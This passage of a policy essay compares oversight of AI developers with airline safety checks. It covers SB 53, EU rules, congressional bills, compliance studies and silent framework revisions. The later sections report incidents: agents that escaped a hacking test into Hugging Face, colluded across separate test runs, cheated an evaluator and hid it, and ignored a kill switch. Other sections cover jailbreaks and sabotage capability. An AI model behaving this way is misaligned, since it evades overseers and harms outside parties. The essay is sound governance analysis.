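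The argument has some force, since a test that a legislature wrote into law in 2025 might be useless by now. But SB 53 is weaker on verification. It doesn't require anyone to observe a developer's tests, so officials depend on what companies report and what employees reveal. The Carnegie report acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its means of evaluation.

### Keeping a promise and meeting a standard

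SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require a developer to publish its own rules and follow them, whereas a pilot has to meet a standard that someone else has approved. If one developer promises ten tests and runs nine, and another promises three and runs all three, only the first has broken its framework under SB 53, California's law, even though it ran more tests.

A developer can also choose which of its promises the law can enforce. OpenAI says it satisfies California's law, SB 53, through its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its older *Preparedness Framework*. Both commit the company not to release a model whose remaining risk is too high, but only the older one commits it to halt further development of a model that reaches the most dangerous level until it has worked out adequate safeguards. The newer framework refers readers to the older one for details of who decides,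 so a court might read them together. But OpenAI could argue that breaking the promise to halt would not violate SB 53, and nobody has tested that argument. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear in any case.

The document makes one OpenAI company responsible for complying in the United States and another in Europe, but it names no executive. OpenAI itself will assess the framework at least once a year, and it says it "may" seek the views of outside experts.

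The EU's law comes closer to an outside standard. Developers must test for systemic risks whether or not they have promised to. Those that sign the EU's code of practice must also give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, so three tests would not be enough for the second developer in the example if they fell well short of good practice. The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable and argues for that level.

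The European penalties are also large enough to affect a decision. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a 3% fine is $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. Running a test properly might delay a launch at a cost of $200 million. The European fine makes that delay worthwhile if the company thinks it otherwise has more than a one-in-three chance of paying the full amount. California's fine is too small to justify the delay even if the company were certain to pay it.

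### Two proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill written by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would require developers to admit outside evaluators during development. OpenAI endorsed it in September. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

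Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the bill's chances in the House. But bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so Trahan would have to reintroduce the bill.

Anthropic has written its own bill and shown it privately to members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises an early draft. The largest developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

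To stop a release, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington of three things:

- The danger is foreseeable and near.
- It could cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.
- It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

No other federal agency could suspend a model. Even so, the arrangement would go further than any current American law, because an outsider could find a fault and a public official could then act on it. The evaluator's duty to report also addresses the problem in Gujarat, where auditors saw violations and left them out of their reports.

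The procedure looks slow for the danger it describes. If an evaluator took the full three days to report and the government needed another week to prepare its case, a model could be in public use for ten days before a judge heard about it. The department would also have to prove a danger that nobody has yet seen at that scale. An airline, by contrast, can ground a pilot for failing a simulator test without showing that a crash is imminent.

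Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which would suit a company that has to comply with several of them. The draft would also impose the same duties on Anthropic's main rivals, which is a legitimate reason to want a law if the alternative is to slow down alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out principles for legislation, says the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

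### Whether the market is enough

Jensen Huang argues that the industry needs no new laws to make its technology safe, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. People who favor relying on market forces usually argue that a developer whose models cause harm will lose customers, investors and staff, and so has a strong reason to test them. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that developers use and could lose sales if safety rules slowed them down. But he signed the accord that calls for outside auditors, so he apparently objects to compulsion rather than to auditing.

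Markets probably give developers good reason to test for faults that customers notice. A business that pays for a coding assistant will soon find out if the assistant deletes files, and can switch to a rival within days.

Customers can't tell if a developer properly tested whether its model would help someone make biological weapons, and the victims of an attack might never have been customers. Even if the market punished failures perfectly, a company could lose no more than it is worth. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company worth $500 billion can avoid a $1 billion delay by skipping a test, and that skipping it adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing the world $2 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the test is worth running. But the company's own expected loss is at most $500 million, less than the delay would cost, so its shareholders gain if it skips the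 test.

Outside auditing can strengthen market forces as well as replace them, because it gives customers, investors and insurers information they could not get themselves. An insurer could charge more to a developer that failed an audit, as the nuclear industry's insurer has done with poorly rated plants. Auditing helps only if the auditor is independent and competent, and a bad audit may be worse than none if it reassures people. Bogen points to finance and aviation as fields where outside assessment has repeatedly fallen short. Those failures are a reason to re-check auditors' work, as the researchers did in Gujarat, rather than to rely on a developer's own word.

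### The airline chain, link by link

The steps that make an American airline crew follow its checklists each have some counterpart at an AI developer.

| Step | At an airline | At an AI developer in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved procedures | The airline writes them and the FAA approves them | The developer writes them; only the EU sets criteria for them |
| Certificate | Nobody can fly without one | No licence to train or release a model |
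| Recurrent checks | An examiner stages emergencies in a simulator | Some self-assessment; no standard test of the testers |
| Line checks | A check pilot or FAA inspector watches a normal flight | Embedded evaluators, by promise |
| Second pilot | Present on every flight and free to object | An advisory group or board, with a veto at some companies |
| Flight data monitoring | Analysts study recordings from ordinary flights | Developers keep and search their own logs |
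| Correction and sanction | Retraining, suspension or dismissal | Fines on the company; in Europe, officials can also restrict or withdraw a model |

In the airline example, the second pilot was the main reason crews followed the checklist. The closest equivalent at OpenAI is the advisory group, but the executives it advises can dismiss its members at will. Giving members longer terms, or letting the board appoint them, would require almost no resources and no new law.

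Check pilots can watch only a tiny share of an airline's flights, but an AI developer makes perhaps a dozen major releases a year, so one team of evaluators could watch the tests for all of them. The chance of being caught, d, could then be far higher than inspectors could make it in aviation. The evaluators would also have to stay between releases, because models can do harm during training and internal use.

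Nobody routinely tests AI safety teams the way airlines test their pilots. An evaluator could do this by training a model to have a hidden dangerous ability, giving it to the safety team without saying what the ability is, and seeing whether the team finds it. This would directly measure how faithfully the team carries out its checks, as the two surgeons did when they deliberately gave their teams a wrong detail. A developer that published the results of its own trials would give outsiders much better evidence of how well it runs its checks than it would by adding another page to its framework.

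## Whether AI developers have run the checks they promised

Nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence how often AI developers run the safety checks they promise. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks remain limited, because most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and there is no standard audit. Most of the evidence comes from company documents, campaigners, former employees and the press.

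Critics often accuse developers of breaking promises without distinguishing between different kinds of failure. A company may skip a check, run it but publish the report late, weaken the rule first so that it no longer has to do what it promised, or run the check on time but so badly that it misses a fault. A late report is usually the least dangerous of these failures, and a bad check is the hardest for outsiders to detect.

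### A score for sixteen companies

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish reports on them and protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

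The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored 13%. The companies did much better on some promises than on others.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 |
| Report what the model should not be used for | 15 of 16 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
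| Test for all the kinds of risk named in the commitments | 2 of 16 |
| Share safety information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 of 16 |

Market forces encourage the first promise, as Wang and colleagues point out, because a report on what a model can do also advertises it. Customers have much less reason to ask whether a company has tested for every risk on a government list. The White House set up no way to monitor the promises and no penalties for breaking them. The companies' record is roughly what one would expect if they mostly kept the promises that also helped their business.

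But a low score doesn't prove that a company skipped a check. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its security in detail. A high score can also mean very little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, many of them because their models made neither. The study measures something close to compliance but provides almost no evidence of fidelity, because nobody repeated the companies' tests.

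None of nine companies earned better than a C+ in a newer, broader index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic came first. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the public promises of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as an unreliable guide to what they do. The grades also reflect governance and transparency, among other things, so they don't show which tests a company ran.

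### Late reports and shorter tests

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the short report that describes a model and its safety tests. It published one about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety beforehand, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. If Google did run those tests before the release, only the report was late. Even so, outsiders could not object to the test results until people had been using the model for weeks. Calling the release experimental also let Google choose when its promise applied. Competition may have encouraged that choice, but no public evidence shows that it did.

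In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes a similar dispute from February 2026 on behalf of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Google updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which then scored 84.6% on one difficult test, compared with 31.1% for the company's existing model, Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the existing model, so the earlier evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released a newer model with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on that newer model all along. Google may well have done the checks, but users had no report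 to read for a week.

Cuts to testing time may be more serious. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers from months to days. Some had less than a week to test its o3 model. One person who had tested GPT-4 two years earlier said they had six months, and that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

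Both accounts could be true. Automated tests can put thousands of known questions to a model overnight, but people need time to think of new ones. Testers working faster could therefore complete every item on OpenAI's list and still be less likely to find a danger that isn't on it. The people who spoke to the newspaper blamed competition for the faster testing. The testers could not have gained more time by being more conscientious, because they did not set the launch date.

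### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having a "High" ability to help with hacking. The Midas Project said that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this rating also required safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model deceiving people, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. It accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards, and so of breaking SB 53, the California law that requires developers to follow their published frameworks.

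OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It called its framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were meant only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI and its Safety Advisory Group thought GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, though OpenAI admitted it had no definitive test for it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

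OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex contains evidence for and against the company's argument that the model lacked long-horizon autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But when the security firm Irregular tested whether the model could plan and carry out attacks in several stages, the model solved none of the challenges. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was much better at sabotage than earlier models, and warned that such gains "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability". OpenAI's argument was of that kind, although Apollo's tests used short tasks in which testers told the model to commit sabotage.

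The card also describes a check that OpenAI clearly ran. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that reliably get past a safeguard. They found six that worked on all six test requests and 14 that worked on at least four. OpenAI said it would fix these jailbreaks but decided they need not delay the release, partly because it had other safeguards. The testers used earlier models with the same safeguard.

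When an item on a pilot's checklist fails, there is usually an agreed consequence. Here OpenAI had to judge how serious the failures were while it was trying to regain its lead in AI coding. Its judgement may still have been right, but outsiders could assess it more easily if OpenAI had published in advance how many jailbreaks, and of what kind, would stop a release.

The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no official finding on the release appears to have followed. Gallagher notes that no independent body could have settled the dispute before the launch. It is unclear from the public record whether OpenAI misread its own rule, wrote it badly or reinterpreted it to avoid a delay. Any of these could have happened without anyone fearing for their job or safety. OpenAI had rated the model "High" as a precaution, which a company trying to avoid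 every inconvenient rule seems unlikely to do.

The Midas Project accuses xAI of breaking its own safety rule. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI had run the test, but said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later xAI model lied 49% of the time, just under the limit. Pollution auditors in Gujarat were caught because they reported hundreds of suspiciously convenient readings, but a single score is not enough to show that xAI manipulated its result.

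### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if a model became dangerous enough to need safeguards Anthropic did not yet have. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. According to a Semafor report at the time, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic announced openly that it had weakened the rule, and its leaders explained why. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told Time that Anthropic could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". This is the logic of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues.

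Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. According to Gallagher, he said the old policy put Anthropic under enormous pressure to conclude that its models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think it had made any unreasonable judgements as a result. Punishment creates a similar problem when people have to report their own mistakes. If a bad test result forces a company to stop work, everyone involved has a reason to hope for a good result, and a team can get one by giving the model too few attempts. A milder consequence could therefore lead to more honest testing.

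But the same argument would justify weakening almost any rule that hurts the company following it. Airlines also lose money when a failed check grounds an aircraft, but they don't let the captain take off anyway if a rival has already left. They can keep the rule because the regulator applies it to everyone and people outside the flight crew can check the result. Anthropic had neither protection. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate a long delay.

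The change shows that a company may abandon its own rule before following it becomes burdensome, even if the people who wrote the rule believed in it. It is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's staff do their tests carefully.

### Changes that companies did not point out

Developers often change their frameworks without saying exactly what they have changed. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version he could find of the frameworks of 12 developers and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, from seven companies. For the eight pairs where the company had published some explanation of the revision, he measured how many of the important changes a reader could learn about from that explanation alone:

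silent revision rate = (changes not mentioned + changes mentioned only vaguely) / all important changes

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy made 86 important changes. The company's explanation omitted 27 of them and described another 31 only vaguely, so 58 of the 86 (67%) were not clearly described. Anthropic said a good deal about why it had loosened its unilateral promises, but its explanation left out that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

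Across the eight pairs, companies failed to identify 64% of changes, including 30% that they did not mention at all. They failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had specified a doubling in the rate of progress. The company removed that figure and announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

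Zhu reports that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened them. This excludes 173 commitments that companies added. If those count as improvements, just under half of all the important changes were for the worse, though this way of counting would favor a company that added ten easy promises and dropped one difficult one. The exact percentages also deserve some caution because Anthropic's language models did much of the coding of the changes and all the independent re-checking, and no second person coded them.

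The study cannot show why companies left changes out of their announcements. Zhu considers an explanation from Diane Vaughan's work on the Challenger launch, in which specialists each see only their own part of an organisation. The people who write an announcement may therefore not know about every change. That could explain why companies omit many changes, but not why they omit unflattering ones more often. A wish to look good explains that better, even if nobody set out to deceive.

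SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks. The rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five completed after. Eight revisions are far too few to measure the law's effect, but there is no sign that the duty made companies more forthcoming. A company can comply by giving a general reason for its revision, much as a pilot can satisfy a listener by answering "set" without looking.

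Evaluators for the Future of Life Institute accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

### Work that OpenAI held back

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI repeatedly stopped or delayed its own work. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the most dangerous in its framework. Reuters reported that OpenAI suspended internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Later that month OpenAI said it had also paused some training for two weeks. It began giving selected customers access to Astra on 3 September.

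These restrictions broadly match the promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to halt work on a model at that level until it has adequate safeguards. But they came a few weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and California's attorney general opened a formal investigation of the break-in that same month. The company's rules, the shock of the incident and outside pressure all gave OpenAI reason to impose the restrictions, so the episode can't show which mattered most. The restrictions were also fairly brief, and OpenAI still released the model.

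OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent bypassed several safeguards and failed to respond to a "kill switch", according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. The Press Trust of India reported that the pause also covered testing and other uses in which the most capable models could operate tools. Such a pause can be costly, but it responds to a failure that has already happened and doesn't show that the checks meant to prevent that failure were good.

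The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the public release it planned for October because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. If the report is right, staff ran a check before release and the company gave up a launch because of the result.

Even so, it is hard to know why OpenAI acted on that result when it had released GPT-5.3-Codex with known jailbreaks. The fault may have been more serious than the jailbreaks. By then, another escape would have been much more embarrassing, and state officials were already asking questions. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight. OpenAI also had Astra on sale already, so it may have given up less by holding back an improved version than by holding back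 Astra itself. No public account suggests that any individual faced a personal penalty for releasing it.

Business jet crews skipped fewer control checks in the months after the Bedford crash, then largely went back to their old habits. OpenAI's caution after July could fade in the same way, so its conduct a year after the last serious incident will be more informative than its conduct a month after.

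### Tests that escaped from the test environment

The July break-in at Hugging Face began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, agents also communicated between test runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator, and tried to hide the cheating. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using and rebuilt the service that hosted it, but the agents made a new board within days of the tests restarting.

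A scorecard like that of Wang and colleagues would credit a company for running such a test, but in this case the test itself caused the harm. OpenAI's engineers had seen unauthorised traffic in May but did not recognise it as a warning.

Anthropic's discoveries suggest that OpenAI was not the only developer with this problem. Anthropic's models had reached the internet from a test environment run by another company, and Anthropic found out only when it searched its records afterwards. The recorder on the Bedford jet also held months of evidence that nobody had analysed. In both cases, people could have found the problem earlier with the equipment they had if somebody had been responsible for looking.

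Neither company had anything to gain from a poorly isolated test environment, so deliberate rule-breaking seems unlikely. Mistakes in setting up the tests and poor follow-up of odd signals fit the public accounts better. Fear of punishment wouldn't have helped an engineer who didn't realise what the traffic meant. But isolating a test environment takes time away from the next release, and executives decide how much time their engineers have for it.

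California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, puts more weight on that decision. He sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta blames a culture that put growth and speed before safety, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). His office called the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because, it said, OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

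No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot" and says it is building more isolated test environments and spending more on stopping misaligned behaviour quickly. It also disclosed in September that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. A spokesperson told CBS News that the company had notified the affected organisations and published its findings (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The lawsuit could produce better evidence than is now public, because it may force OpenAI to hand over messages showing what staff knew in May and what their managers told them to do about it.

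### David Robinson on OpenAI's culture

In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express article *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. After resigning in 2026, he wrote in The Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks is needed.

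He mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems emerge. He wants AI developers to run "like nuclear power plants or busy airports", with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. People Matters reports that he told readers to look beyond particular rules and new laws to culture. His position is closest to the view that design and working habits matter most.

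Press accounts of the essay do not describe a particular test that OpenAI skipped. Robinson criticizes the care and time that went into the work as a whole, which an outsider would struggle to judge from 12 finished safety reports. He was much better placed to judge it than most critics, but he was one witness with a strong opinion, and colleagues who thought the checks were adequate had less reason to write an essay about them.

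An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Its conduct since July supports the second claim. But most of the pauses came after something went wrong, which is what Robinson objects to. The clearest exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI shelved.

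Culture and outside pressure are also harder to separate than Robinson suggests. Airlines and nuclear plants became careful while regulators, insurers and rivals were watching them, and after frightening accidents. An AI developer could copy their redundancy without the outside supervision, but its managers would have to keep funding that redundancy even when a competitor released something first.

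According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson said that he should have stayed and fought to change OpenAI's thinking, but that the pace of work there had made this nearly impossible.
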